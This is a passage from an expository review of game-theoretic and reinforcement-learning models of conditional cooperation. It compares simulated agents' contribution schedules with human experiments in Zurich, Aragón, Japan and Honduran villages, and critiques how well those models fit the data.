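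The networks' inaccuracy also makes agents with identical values behave differently. This resembles the variety among people, but people may differ because they want different things.

### Altruism with an income target

Jäger and Reisinger also simulated agents without conformity or fairness values, fixing self-interest at 0.5 and raising altruism from 0.4 to 0.6. As altruism rose, the agents went from free riding to hump-shaped contribution schedules to conditional cooperation. This is surprising because a pure altruist with a steady need for money gives less when others give more.

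To solve this case by hand, we need the number that the model treats as the maximum payoff, which the paper does not give. We infer from the reported curves that it is 48, and the calculations in this part depend on that inference. With self-interest and altruism both at 0.5 and the others contributing 10 on average, a maximum of 48 puts the top of the hump at a contribution of exactly 10, as Jäger and Reisinger report. The number 48 is 20 + 1.4 × 20, a player's own tokens plus the largest possible return from the pool, although nobody can have both. The most Ann can actually earn is 41 tokens, by keeping everything while the others give everything, but using 41 would put the top of the hump at about 1.

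On that scale, a self-interest of 0.5 means that Ann wants 24 tokens for herself. An altruism of 0.6 means that she wants the others to have 28.8 on average. They can never earn more than 28, so this target is always out of reach and she keeps giving until her own payoff is down to 24:

g = (1.05m − 4) / 0.65, up to a limit of 20.

Ann gives nothing until the others give about 4 on average. She gives 10 when they average 10, and everything once they average a little over 16. When the others give more, Ann gets richer, and she puts everything above her own target into the pool.

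The altruist's falling schedule depended on the earlier assumption that extra money doesn't lose its value to Ann too quickly. This model drops that assumption by making each token she earns below 24 count eleven times as much as each token above 24. Someone who has a fixed idea of what she needs and gladly passes on the surplus could therefore cooperate conditionally out of altruism alone.

With altruism at 0.5, she wants 24 tokens for the others too. Her giving rises along the same line until all four give 10, which leaves everybody with 24. When the others give more than 10, they need less from her to reach 24, so she gives (4 − 0.05m)/0.35. With altruism at 0.4, her target for the others is 19.2 tokens, which they exceed even if nobody gives, so she free rides.

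| Ann's values (all others zero) | Others give 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-interest 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conformity 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 13.6 |
| Self-interest 0.5, altruism 0.5 | 0 | 1.9 | 10 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| Self-interest 0.5, altruism 0.6 | 0 | 1.9 | 10 | 18.1 | 20 |
| Fairness 0.7 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

Jäger and Reisinger did not run the simulation in the last row, though they mention that fairness could also produce conditional cooperation. If the other three players give equal amounts, an agent with fairness above about 0.67 and no other value matches them exactly, because each token it gives lowers the Gini coefficient enough to be worth the money. Such an agent would match less closely if it were trained among players who choose at random, since their contributions would usually differ.

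### How good the match is

To compare the model with people, Jäger and Reisinger simulated a population of the same size as the Zurich one, with the same shares of free riders, conditional cooperators and hump-shaped contributors. They gave each group the values that suited it. The shares therefore come from the experiment, and the model explains only the shape of each group's schedule.

Those shapes agree qualitatively. The conditional cooperators' highest contributions are also close to the human ones, and the hump peaks at 10 in both. The matching peak is less impressive than it looks, because setting both values to 0.5 was enough to put it there. On the inferred scale, each player earns half the maximum payoff when everybody gives half, whatever the multiplier.

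Using a multiplier of 1.6 instead of 1.4 matters more for some motives than for others. The conformist's minimum at an average of 20 would fall only from 13.6 tokens to 12.7, but the hump would change more. With 1.4 it is slight, because the exact solution falls only from 10 tokens to 8.6. With 1.6, and the scale adjusted in the same way, Ann gives 15 − 0.5m beyond the peak and ends at 5, which is closer to the steady decline that Fischbacher and colleagues saw in their hump-shaped contributors. The altruist with a diminishing weight followed the same line earlier, so a hump of this kind is an altruist's falling schedule with its left side cut off by a need for income.

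Jäger and Reisinger say they chose the values by reasonable assumption and did not optimise them, so a closer fit is possible. A closer fit would not help identify the motive, because conformity at 0.8, altruism at 0.6 and fairness at 0.7 all produce schedules that a researcher would classify as conditional cooperation, and the model was never tested on a second set of choices that could distinguish them. Giving is also very sensitive to the altruism value, going from free riding to giving everything between about 0.42 and 0.58.

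The model shows that agents can cooperate conditionally without altruism, kindness or an expectation of future rewards. An agent will do so if it tolerates only a limited gap in payoffs and learns about the game from random play. Fehr and Schmidt had already proved something similar for players who know their own preferences. Jäger and Reisinger add that an agent can learn by trial and error how much to give in response to others' giving, without being told what it is maximising.

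### Reinforcement learners with five motives

Bühren, Haarde and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences in the public goods game*, also combined several motives, but compared their agents with people in a repeated game. The human data came from an earlier experiment by Bühren and Dannenberg, who sorted people into groups of five by how much they had given in a first game. The groups played rounds with 100 tokens each and a return of 0.3, and could vote to fine anyone who gave less than 100. A mild scheme cost each member 5 tokens and fined offenders 50, while a severe scheme cost 20 and fined them 90.

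Each simulated agent has a weighted sum of five motives: its own payoff, inequality aversion, the wish to be ahead, social welfare and altruism. The names do not match the definitions used so far. The altruism term is simply the agent's own contribution, so it is a warm glow. The inequality term is

100 − (sum of squared distances between each contribution and the group average) / 125.

Bühren and colleagues' formula for inequality aversion compares contributions, not payoffs. The two comparisons give the same result without fines but different results with them. Under severe punishment, somebody who gives nothing ends up only 10 tokens ahead of somebody who gives 100. An inequality-averse agent would hardly mind that gap, but the formula still counts a difference of 100. Jäger and Reisinger, by contrast, call a comparison of payoffs conformity.

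The weights determine most of the result in advance. Bühren and colleagues chose them so that one more token in the pool lowers the utility of "low cooperators" and raises that of "high cooperators". "Middle cooperators" get 0.55 on their own payoff, 0.1 on inequality, 0.15 on welfare and 0.2 on altruism, which leaves a slight loss of 0.027 for each token. If we add the pull of the inequality term, the best contribution for a middle cooperator works out at

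g = m − 21,

where m is again the others' average. So this agent's ideal is a one-for-one conditional cooperator who gives 21 tokens less than everyone else. For a high cooperator it is m + 62.5, up to 100.

Five middle cooperators who followed that rule would undercut one another until nobody gave anything. In the simulation, they still gave 56 tokens on average after 300 rounds, with large differences between runs. The agents had not found their best choice, because a loss of 0.027 per token is hard to notice by trial and error. Their moderate generosity therefore reflects slow learning as much as their preferences.

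The agents learn by keeping a running score for every possible contribution and choosing high-scoring ones more often. They choose before seeing what the others have given, so researchers could not elicit a contribution schedule from them. After the tenth round, each agent has a 20 percent chance of copying what a randomly chosen groupmate did last. Bühren and colleagues treat this as a way of exploring, and found that it made learning much faster. It is the only part of the model where an agent copies another regardless of how it values the outcome.

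| Group | Fines | Human payoff | Simulated payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High cooperators | None | 141 | 147 |
| High cooperators | Severe | 122 | 130 |
| Middle cooperators | None | 114 | 128 |
| Low cooperators | None | 108 | 100 |
| Low cooperators | Mild | 101 | 45 |
| Low cooperators | Severe | 106 | 130 |

The model fits high cooperators well and low cooperators badly. Purely selfish agents kept free riding under mild fines, which was the best they could do individually, and lost half their income. People in the same position did not. Under severe fines, selfish agents gave all 100 tokens, whereas people gave 84. To account for the difference, Bühren and colleagues added a second kind of low cooperator, with a weight of 0.4 on being ahead of the others. Those agents gave about 2 tokens and ended with a payoff of −7, much further from the human figure than the selfish agents'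 payoff. Some mixture of the two kinds might fit, but its proportions would be another parameter chosen after seeing the data.

When the agents could vote on fines, most selfish agents chose severe punishment and most high cooperators chose none. This matched the choices of the people who had been told how much their groupmates gave in the sorting game, though the simulation was meant to represent those who had not been told. The agents also had 1,600 rounds to learn, compared with 24 for the people.

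Bühren and colleagues point out that their model leaves out trust and reciprocity because it scores outcomes, not intentions. Jäger and Reisinger's model has the same gap, so neither model can be used to test whether people respond to kindness.

### Agents since 2024

Later models mostly do not give agents a list of named values. In *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (Kulkarni and Brunswicker, 2024), agents instead compare their own payoff with a fixed aspiration. Four players have one token each, and each token given returns 0.4 to every player. An agent is satisfied if it earns at least 1, which is what everyone earns when nobody gives. Suppose Ann planned to give 0.6 and did so. If the others also gave 0.6 each, she earns 1.36, is satisfied, and plans to give 0.66 next time. If they gave nothing, she earns 0.64, is not satisfied, and plans to give 0.51. Her actual contribution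 varies randomly around the plan.

Ann gives more after others have given more, a pattern that resembles human data from repeated games, but she does not care about the others' payoffs or behaviour. Kulkarni and Brunswicker describe such agents as guided by social norms, but the aspiration in their formula is a constant that does not depend on what others do. The agents' rule is a form of payoff-based learning. Such learning could explain why people follow one another from round to round, but not the Zurich schedules, which people filled in for a single game before they had earned anything.

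Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, come closest to conformity in the sense used here. Their game, Clean Up, looks like a simple video game. Five players earn rewards by picking apples, but apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a river. The agents learn from the apples they pick plus an added penalty:

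penalty = α × (how far I clean less than average) + β × (how far I clean more than average).

The fairness term uses Fehr and Schmidt's form, with contributions in place of payoffs. In it, α is about 15 times as large as β, so agents mainly avoid doing less than their share. Equal contributions don't guarantee equal payoffs in this game, because a player's income also depends on how many apples it picks.

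Hughes and colleagues compared the agents with 120 people. Both cleaned much more when players could recognise one another and see who had contributed than when everyone was anonymous. This agreement is partly built in, because the penalty depends on the agents' information about contributions, which the experimenters scrambled in the anonymous condition. It is more telling that people and agents both shared the work by taking turns at the river when players were identifiable, rather than by dividing it into territories, because nothing in the penalty favours either arrangement.

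Hughes and colleagues interpret the penalty as a concern for reputation. They argue that agents which only compare payoffs should behave the same whether or not they are anonymous, and so could not reproduce the human result. This favours a motive based on contributions over one based on outcomes, at least when other people are watching. The argument applies less to the Zurich table, which people filled in anonymously.

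Agents that compare payoffs also need to know them. Players in the laboratory game can work out what the others earn, but in most of life people cannot see how much others have gained from a shared project. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learns a model of its own rewards and applies it to what it sees the others do, as a person might imagine being in somebody else's place. In Clean Up, inequality-averse agents with these estimates produced more than agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent earned more than twice as much. The study aimed to make agents cooperate and had no human players, but it shows that fairness outside the laboratory requires some way of judging what others earn, while conformity requires only seeing what they give.

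When simulated players only copy one another, conformity can lower cooperation as well as raise it. Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026), in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, placed 1,000 simulated players in networks, where each either gives or doesn't. A player considers copying a random neighbour and is more likely to do so if the neighbour earns more, or if many players nearby behave like that neighbour. Players differ in how much weight they give to each of these. Conformity raised cooperation when everyone had the same number of neighbours. It lowered cooperation in networks with a few highly connected players, because those players began to follow their less connected neighbours instead of leading them. These are only simulations, and the result depends on treating conformity as indifferent between giving and not giving, whereas the raters in Cologne condemned stinginess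 more than generosity.

Researchers can build realistic simulated players without modelling people's motives. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) uses neural networks trained to predict what real players would contribute next from what everyone had contributed and received so far. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) does the same for a shared resource that players can exhaust. Such networks can learn conditional cooperation from the data without a formula for it, so researchers can use them to try out new rules before testing them on people, but they don't explain why people give.

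Hausladen and colleagues also assume that players maximise a reward, but they estimate the reward function from people's decisions instead of specifying it in advance. They argue that earlier classifications presuppose the reward function, and that this may be why those studies leave between 16 and 32 percent of people in a category such as "other" or "confused". Estimating the function avoids the arbitrary choice of values that weakens Jäger and Reisinger's comparison, but it can't distinguish fairness from conformity, because the decisions come from games with equal endowments and equal returns.

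## A norm term in a prisoner's dilemma with 625 players

Most of the simulated agents described so far care only about payoffs, and researchers chose their values by hand. In *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior*, Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues (2016) gave their agent a separate term for obeying a social norm and estimated that term's strength from two large experiments.

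### The experiment in Aragón

The data come from *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012). On 20 December 2011, 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 logged in from 42 secondary schools in Aragón, Spain. The software placed 625 of them on a 25 × 25 grid whose edges wrapped around, so everyone had four neighbours. The other 604 played on an irregular network, where each had between 2 and 16 neighbours.

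In each round, a student either cooperated with all her neighbours or defected against all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 units each. A defector earned 10 from a cooperator, who got nothing, and two defectors got nothing. So if three of Ann's four neighbours cooperate, she earns 21 by cooperating and 30 by defecting. If none of them do, she earns nothing either way, which makes this a "weak" prisoner's dilemma. Because her one choice applies to all her neighbours, the game resembles a public goods game.

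After each round the students saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned. They played 51 rounds (Realpe-Gómez and colleagues count 52) without knowing when the game would end. Cooperation started at about 60 percent, dropped quickly to about 40 and then sank slowly. Over the last ten rounds it averaged 31 percent on the grid and 36 percent on the network. The irregular network did not support the higher cooperation that many theorists had expected.

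### Moody conditional cooperation

The students were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated, but mainly if they had cooperated themselves in the previous round. Researchers call this moody conditional cooperation. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues fitted one straight line for students who had just cooperated and another for those who had just defected.

| Student's own last choice | Network | Chance of cooperating if no neighbour did | If all neighbours did |
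| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperated | Grid | 46% | 58% |
| Defected | Grid | 35% | 20% |
| Cooperated | Irregular | 48% | 60% |
| Defected | Irregular | 31% | 28% |

Even after cooperating, a student's chance of cooperating again rose by only 12 percentage points between the two extremes. Contribution tables show a much steeper response. After defecting, students on the grid cooperated less when more of their neighbours had cooperated, as though they were exploiting generous neighbours. On the irregular network, this drop was too small to distinguish from zero.

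To check that students were really responding to their neighbours, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues moved each student's whole sequence of choices to a random position in the network and recalculated the lines, repeating this a million times. The effect of neighbours disappeared, but the gap between students who had just cooperated and those who had just defected remained, because each student's choices were still in their original order.

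Differences between students could produce that gap without any effect of mood. Suppose half of the students cooperate in half of the rounds and the other half in a tenth of them, all choosing at random. Anyone who has just cooperated probably belongs to the first half, so people cooperate 43 percent of the time after cooperating and 24 percent after defecting. This 19-point gap is about the same as the one on the grid when three tenths of the neighbours cooperate. Real students did differ this much. A few cooperated in more than 70 percent of rounds and many in fewer than 20 percent. An earlier Spanish experiment, *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, found that 25 to 45 percent of players almost always did the same thing. Shuffling the order of each student's choices would remove any effect of mood but keep the differences between students, so it would show how much of the gap comes from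 those differences.

### Learning with a norm term

The model starts from experience-weighted attraction, a theory of learning that the economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho published in 1999. Unlike the payoff-based learners described earlier, a learner of this kind also considers what she would have earned from the option she did not choose. Realpe-Gómez and colleagues use a simplified version in which the two kinds of earnings count equally. Their agent carries a running total D, her drive to cooperate, and chooses as follows:

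chance of cooperating = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × D))

new D = (1 − α) × old D + ΔU

The first line is the logit rule again, with β as the inverse of the error parameter μ, so she acts on her drive more reliably when β is larger. The parameter α measures forgetting. When α is 1, she remembers only the last round, and when it is 0, she weighs her whole history equally.

ΔU is what the latest round adds to the drive. For a purely selfish agent it is the payoff from cooperating minus the payoff from defecting, averaged over her neighbours. Against a defector the two payoffs are the same, and against a cooperator cooperating earns 3 units less. If n of her four neighbours cooperated, the difference is −3 × n/4. The norm adds a second part:

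ΔU = −3 × n/4 + h × [(2s − 1) + w₁ × n/4 + w₂ × s × n/4]

Here s is 1 if she cooperated and 0 if she defected, and h is the weight of the norm. The bracket measures how strongly she feels the norm of cooperating. Its first term, for consistency with her own conduct, is +1 if she has just cooperated and −1 if she has just defected. The second term grows with the share of neighbours who cooperated. The third also grows with this share, but only if she cooperated too, and it produces the moody pattern.

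In the earlier quadratic penalty, the norm was whatever the others gave. In this model, the norm always favours cooperation, and the neighbours only strengthen or weaken it. The consistency term doesn't represent conformity, because Ann could be consistent with herself even if she had no neighbours.

### Ann on the grid

The published fit for the grid gives α = 0.44. Multiplying everything by β, so that the drive feeds directly into the chance of cooperating, the push from each round works out at

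after cooperating: 0.38 + 0.09 × n

after defecting: −0.38 − 0.22 × n

Suppose Ann starts with a 58 percent chance of cooperating, the fitted starting value, which corresponds to a drive of 0.32.

| Round | Chance of cooperating | Ann's choice | Cooperating neighbours | Push | New drive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 58% | Cooperates | 2 | +0.56 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 68% | Defects | 1 | −0.60 | −0.19 |
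| 3 | 45% | Defects | 3 | −1.04 | −1.15 |
| 4 | 24% | | | | |

In the first round she keeps 56 percent of her old drive, or 0.18, and adds 0.56. This raises her chance of cooperating to 68 percent, but she happens to defect in the second round, which lowers it to 45 percent. Had she cooperated, it would have been 71 percent going into the third round. In the third round she defects again while three neighbours cooperate. Her chance of cooperating falls to 24 percent, compared with 38 percent if nobody had cooperated, because defecting earns her a higher payoff when three neighbours cooperate.

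### How much the norm term explains

To estimate these values, Realpe-Gómez and colleagues started with the heights and slopes of the two lines and the average cooperation over the last ten rounds. Their equations convert these five numbers into α and the products of β with the norm terms. They then searched for values that stayed close to the measurements and also reproduced the decline over the rounds.

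On the grid, cooperation in the fitted model falls from 58 percent to 54, 50, 47 and 44, and eventually settles at 35, a little above the students' 31. Because the fit is a compromise, the gap between the two lines when no neighbour cooperates is 18 points in the model, compared with 11 for the students.

The decline in cooperation can be explained without a norm. With h set to zero, α kept at 0.44 and β at 0.3, a selfish, forgetful agent's probability of cooperating falls from 58 percent to 42, 36 and then 34, where it stays. It never reaches zero because forgetting keeps pulling it back toward 50 percent. Lowering α and β by the same proportion slows the fall without changing where it ends, so a model without a norm can match average cooperation about as closely as we like.

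The selfish version can't produce moodiness. It counts earned and forgone payoffs equally, so the agent reacts to her neighbours the same way whatever she did herself, and she cooperates less when they cooperate more. Realpe-Gómez and colleagues point out that the gap between the lines disappears without the consistency term, and that the slopes become equal without the third term. Both arguments assume that everyone is alike. If some people cooperate more often than others, the gap appears even if nobody cares about consistency.

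They also say that the model reproduces the spread of individual cooperation rates, but the comparisons they present cover only the average over time and the two lines. The version they fitted describes a single representative agent, so it has no spread. The full model could produce one, since identical agents drift apart after a few chance choices, as Ann's second round shows. They present no test of whether it would produce students who almost never cooperate and others who almost always do.

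The effect of the norm is also hard to separate from that of money. On the grid, each additional cooperating neighbour makes an agent who has just defected less cooperative, by an amount that depends on the temptation to defect minus the pull of her neighbours' example. Only the net effect can be estimated, because the data do not determine β, as Realpe-Gómez and colleagues acknowledge. If β is 0.3, the pull of four cooperating neighbours is worth 0.06 units against a temptation of 3. If β is 1, it is worth 2.1 units. Ann makes the same choices in both cases. Realpe-Gómez and colleagues report a poor fit when they leave this pull out, which is hard to reconcile with their equations, since a suitable β would make up for its absence.

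The third term is therefore the only influence of other people's conduct that the data identify, and it too can be interpreted in two ways. Someone who cooperated and met cooperation may keep cooperating because the norm feels stronger or because she is returning a favour.

### The claim about a critical point

Realpe-Gómez and colleagues also conclude from the fitted values that groups of people sit near what physicists call a critical point, where small causes have large effects. When people react to one another, a small rise in cooperation leads to further rises. Suppose something makes people cooperate one percentage point more, and each extra point of cooperation in the group eventually brings out another half point from its members. The total rise is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2 points. At the critical point, each point would bring out a whole further point, and the sum would have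 no limit.

In the model, critical points form a line in the space of parameter values. On one side of the line, a group has a single stable level of cooperation. On the other it has two, and which one it reaches depends on its history. The fitted values for the grid lie 11 percent away from the line, and those for the irregular network 3 percent. From these values we can calculate that a push that would directly raise cooperation by one point would raise it by about 1.6 points in total on the grid and 2.7 on the network. These multipliers are modest, but the network's grows quickly as its parameters approach the line. Moving them by about 3 percent, onto the line, would raise the steady level of cooperation from 35 to 63 percent.

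Realpe-Gómez and colleagues compare this with evidence from ant colonies and bird flocks, and suggest that a group in this position adapts well to change because it is neither rigid nor disorganised. The idea is interesting but has little support, because the experiment did not include a disturbance to test whether the students would overreact. The group's estimated position also depends on the gap between the two lines, which the model attributes entirely to consistency. If stable differences between people explain part of the gap, the estimate shifts.

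The follow-up, *Evolutionary advantages of turning points in human cooperative behaviour* (Vilone, Realpe-Gómez and Andrighetto, 2021), looks for the same thing in the earlier experiment, where 169 people played on a grid with eight neighbours each. It drops the learning model and uses the moody rule directly. After defecting, a player has a 20 percent chance of cooperating. After cooperating, a player has a 40 percent chance plus 8.5 percentage points for each neighbour who cooperated, which comes to 99.5 percent with seven cooperating neighbours and certainty with eight.

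When Vilone and colleagues simulated a population made up only of such players, cooperation jumped to 100 percent once the step per neighbour reached about 9 points. When they then let successful strategies spread, moody players with a 9-point step eliminated defectors who made up 5 percent of the population. With a 5-point step they eliminated only some of the defectors, and with a 15-point step they forgave too much and died out. So the measured step of 8.5 points is close to the value that protects cooperators best.

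Vilone and colleagues concede that this is not a true critical point and call it "quasi-critical", but they still say both experiments show signs of criticality. By their measure, however, the Aragón students are far from the turning point. On the grid, the students' chance of cooperating again started at 46 percent and rose by only 3 points per neighbour. It would have to rise by about 14 points per neighbour to reach certainty. The two studies therefore describe different thresholds and do not confirm each other.

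### Learners who ignore their neighbours' choices

Moody behaviour can also come from reinforcement learning, a simpler source than a norm. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014), an early attempt to derive the behaviour from learning, compared several ways players might change their strategies and found that only reinforcement learning sustained moody conditional cooperation. But its players already followed a rule that referred to their neighbours' choices. In *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016) object that this builds the result into the model. Their own simulated players know only what they did and what they earned.

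Like Kulkarni and Brunswicker's agents, such a player compares her payoff with a fixed aspiration. She becomes more likely to repeat what she did if she earned more than that, and less likely if she earned less. In their game, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose Ann's aspiration is 0.5 and she intends to cooperate with a chance of 50 percent. With the settings Ezaki and colleagues use, one round changes that chance as follows:

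| Ann's choice | No neighbour cooperated | All neighbours cooperated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperated | 40% | 88% |
| Defected | 40% | 3% |

Ann earns more when her neighbours cooperate, whether she cooperated or defected herself, so she becomes more likely to repeat her last move. This makes her look like a moody conditional cooperator, although she has never observed her neighbours. In simulations, 100 such players were placed on a grid and did the opposite of what they intended a fifth of the time. The moody pattern appeared over a range of settings and persisted when up to half the players always defected.

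The full recipe does not apply to the Aragón experiment, however. It works best when the aspiration level lies between the payoff for being exploited and the payoff for mutual defection. Both payoffs were zero in the students' game, so there was no level between them.

Newer simulations suggest that reinforcement learners can also behave like other human types. *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (2025) describes learners with a hump-shaped response, who switch to defection in very cooperative neighbourhoods because defecting earns a higher payoff there.

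In *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (2017), Horita, Takezawa and colleagues tested the idea on 200 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. In groups of four, the students played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and 20 rounds of a public goods game with the Zurich return of 0.4. Half kept the same partners and half got new ones every round. Horita and colleagues fitted four models to the students' choices. In the first, players respond to the others' last choices, and in the second, moody one, they also respond to their own last choice. The other two are reinforcement learning models, in which players use only their own choices and payoffs. In the Bush–Mosteller model, a player has an aspiration like Ann's, and in the Roth–Erev model, a player keeps a running score of what each action has earned.

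The table gives the Akaike information criterion, a close relative of the BIC, so lower values are again better. It can be negative.

| Game and partners | Conditional | Moody | Bush–Mosteller | Roth–Erev |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma, same | 2,423 | 2,037 | 1,901 | 1,899 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, new | 2,279 | 1,869 | 1,522 | 1,611 |
| Public goods game, same | 1,316 | 715 | 820 | 745 |
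| Public goods game, new | 757 | −160 | −218 | −222 |

The learners do better in three of the four cases, and the moody rule does better in the public goods game with fixed partners. Horita and colleagues conclude that the learners describe people roughly as accurately as the moody rule. The result shows that a model can fit without using groupmates' choices, but the students saw those choices and may still have responded to them.

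The learning models also have the advantage of a longer memory, which has little to do with payoffs. After a student defects ten times in a row, both give her a very low chance of cooperating, while the moody rule uses only the previous round and treats her like anyone else who has just defected. The learning models most outperformed the moody rule in the prisoner's dilemma with new partners, where students hardly responded to one another. The best-fitting aspiration was also lower than the smallest possible payoff, so every outcome satisfied the player and made her more likely to repeat what she had done. Much of what the learning models capture may therefore be habit, and a moody rule with a longer memory would make a fairer comparison.

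One pattern in the Japanese data seems to favour a norm. When students with fixed partners had just defected in the prisoner's dilemma, they became more cooperative if more of their groupmates had cooperated, the opposite of what happened on the Spanish grid. A payoff learner should become less cooperative, because defecting earns her more when more of her groupmates cooperate. Horita and colleagues report that their fitted learners still reproduce the pattern in simulations, presumably because people in cooperative groups have built up a strong habit of cooperating that one defection does not erase. The norm model can produce the pattern more directly, if the influence of complying neighbours outweighs the temptation to defect.

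None of Horita and colleagues' four candidate models had a norm term. Realpe-Gómez and colleagues did not fit the payoff learners to the Aragón choices, but they suggest that a more general version of their model, one that includes a payoff learner as a special case, could settle the comparison between the two kinds of model.

### Separating payoffs from choices

Fitting both models to these experiments might still not settle it, for a reason that Realpe-Gómez and colleagues give. In the Aragón game, a student earned 7 units for each cooperating neighbour by cooperating and 10 by defecting. So if Ann cooperated and earned 21, three neighbours cooperated, and if she defected and earned 20, two did. A player who knows her own choice and payoff therefore knows how many neighbours cooperated. Any rule based on that number can be rewritten as a rule based on her own choice and payoff, and vice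 versa. The same is true of the Japanese prisoner's dilemma, in which a player started each round with 25 yen, paid 15 to cooperate and received 10 for each cooperating groupmate.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that the students' choices did not depend on differences in what their neighbours earned. This counts against the idea that people copy whoever is doing best, but it does not show whether they learn from their own earnings.

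An experiment has to break the link between payoffs and choices to tell the two accounts apart. In the public goods game, Burton-Chellew and Guérin showed some players only the payoffs and others only the choices. This design can show which information people use, but it can't show why, because a player who sees only payoffs can still work out what the others did and follow the norm.

A random bonus would better distinguish payoff learning from norm following. Suppose Ann cooperates and sees that two of her four neighbours did too, which earns her 14 units. A coin toss then adds or subtracts 14, so she ends up with either 28, as if all her neighbours had cooperated, or nothing, as if none had. If Ann learns from payoffs, she becomes more likely to cooperate again after receiving 28 and less likely after receiving nothing. If she follows the norm, she responds to the fact that two neighbours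 cooperated and ignores the coin.

The opposite test is to let Ann see choices that don't affect her earnings, for instance by paying the benefits of her neighbours' cooperation to somebody else. A payoff learner would learn nothing from those choices. If Ann still cooperated more when her neighbours did, the reason could not be her payoffs or a wish to return a favour, because their cooperation would not have benefited her.

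## Conformity over repeated rounds, in the laboratory and in 134 Honduran villages

What a conformist gives in one round becomes part of what the others copy in the next. In the model in Carpenter's *When in Rome* (2004), conformity can either sustain a high level of giving over many rounds or speed up its collapse, depending on how many people free ride at the start.

### Copying the commonest choice

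People in Carpenter's model contribute either all of their 20 tokens or none. They play in groups of five with a return of 0.75, so free riding always earns 5 tokens more than contributing. People drift toward whatever earns more. If p is the share of free riders, this drift alone gives

growth in p = 5 × p × (1 − p).

Carpenter then adds a pull toward the majority, 20 × p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1), which shrinks free riding when p is below a half and increases it when p is above. If payoffs and conformity count equally, the two combine to

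growth in p = p × (1 − p) × (20p − 7.5).

Free riding now dies out if fewer than 37.5 percent of people free ride at the start, and takes over if more do. Conformity slows its spread while free riders make up between 37.5 and 62.5 percent of people, and speeds it up once their share passes 62.5 percent.

To test the model, Carpenter had 165 people play ten periods, reshuffling the groups of five after each one. In five sessions, players learned only their group's total contribution. In the other five, they also saw how much each groupmate had given, but not which person had given it. Carpenter reasoned that people need to see individual contributions to know what most of the others are doing.

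Players in both kinds of session began by giving about half their tokens. Those who saw individual contributions gave slightly more at first and then cut back faster, as the model predicts. The overall difference is statistically significant, but the test treats the ten periods of a session as separate observations, and there were only five sessions of each kind.

Seeing individual contributions also kept players' choices closer together. By the last period, the variance of the amounts they kept was 29.5, compared with 56.5 in the other sessions, where the most common choices were to keep nothing and to keep 15 tokens. Conformity, which the narrower spread seems to suggest, doesn't easily explain why contributions fell faster among players who saw individual contributions. Their most common choice was to give half in both the first and last periods, so copying it should have kept them giving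 half.

Carpenter also estimated how strongly people responded to free riders. In the ordinary sessions, players whose groups were all free riders kept 4.3 to 4.8 more tokens in the next period than players whose groups had none. Seeing individual contributions increased that response by only 0.2 to 0.5 tokens. The largest estimate counts everyone who gave half or less as a free rider, including people who made the most common choice.

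So most of the response was already there when players saw only the total. They could work out the others' average from it, and the conformist described earlier needs only that average. The experiment measures the added effect of seeing individual contributions, which need not be conformity either. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, an inequality-averse player matches the lowest contributor, whom she can identify only if she sees individual contributions.

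Carpenter argues that conformity explains the decline in contributions among strangers better than conditional cooperation does, because punishing new groupmates for what earlier ones did makes little sense. This is a good objection to the idea that people withhold contributions as punishment. But Fischbacher and Gächter's subjects also changed groups every round, and they gave less because each disappointing group lowered their expectations of the next.

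### Two paths in Honduras

*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* describes a much larger experiment, in which 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages played ten rounds in 2022 and 2023. The researchers randomly assigned players within each village to groups of five that stayed together throughout. Players sat in the same room but saw only avatars on a tablet, so they did not know which of their neighbours were in their group. They also did not know how many rounds they would play. Each player had 12 lempiras per round, and the researchers doubled the pool and divided it equally, so each lempira contributed returned the familiar 0.4 to every member. Rural people in the area earn about 50 lempiras a day, and most players took home several times that.

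Average giving fell only from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, but the number of people who gave nothing rose from 165 to 224, while the number who gave everything stayed near 225. After the third round, contributions clustered around a low and a high level. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which each player is in one of two hidden states, a low one with an average contribution of 4.1 lempiras and a high one with an average of 9.1. From one round to the next, players in the low state had a 1 percent chance of moving to the high state, and players in the high state had a 3 percent chance of moving to the low one.

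In the raw choices, 69 percent of players who gave at least 6 lempiras in the first round also did so in the last, compared with 18 percent of those who first gave less. But 43 percent of all players crossed the 6-lempira line at least twice, and the model treats many of these crossings as noise.

The researchers also report a critical mass of about 60 percent (margin of error 55 to 64 percent). When that share of a village's players gave more than 5.75 lempiras in the first round, the village had an even chance of finishing high. They take this as a sign that early cooperation breeds more cooperation. However, a threshold of this size would appear even if players did not influence one another. For example, 69 percent of high starters and 18 percent of low starters in every village might finish high whatever their groupmates did. If a share s of a village started high, the share finishing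 high would then be 0.18 + 0.51s, which reaches one half when s is about 63 percent.

Villages are also an odd place to look for a critical mass, since players saw only the contributions of their own group. People who gave less than 5.75 tended to give more in the next round, and people who gave more tended to give less. The researchers call 5.75 a tipping point, but contributions move away from a tipping point, and these moved toward 5.75.

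### Did villagers follow last round's average?

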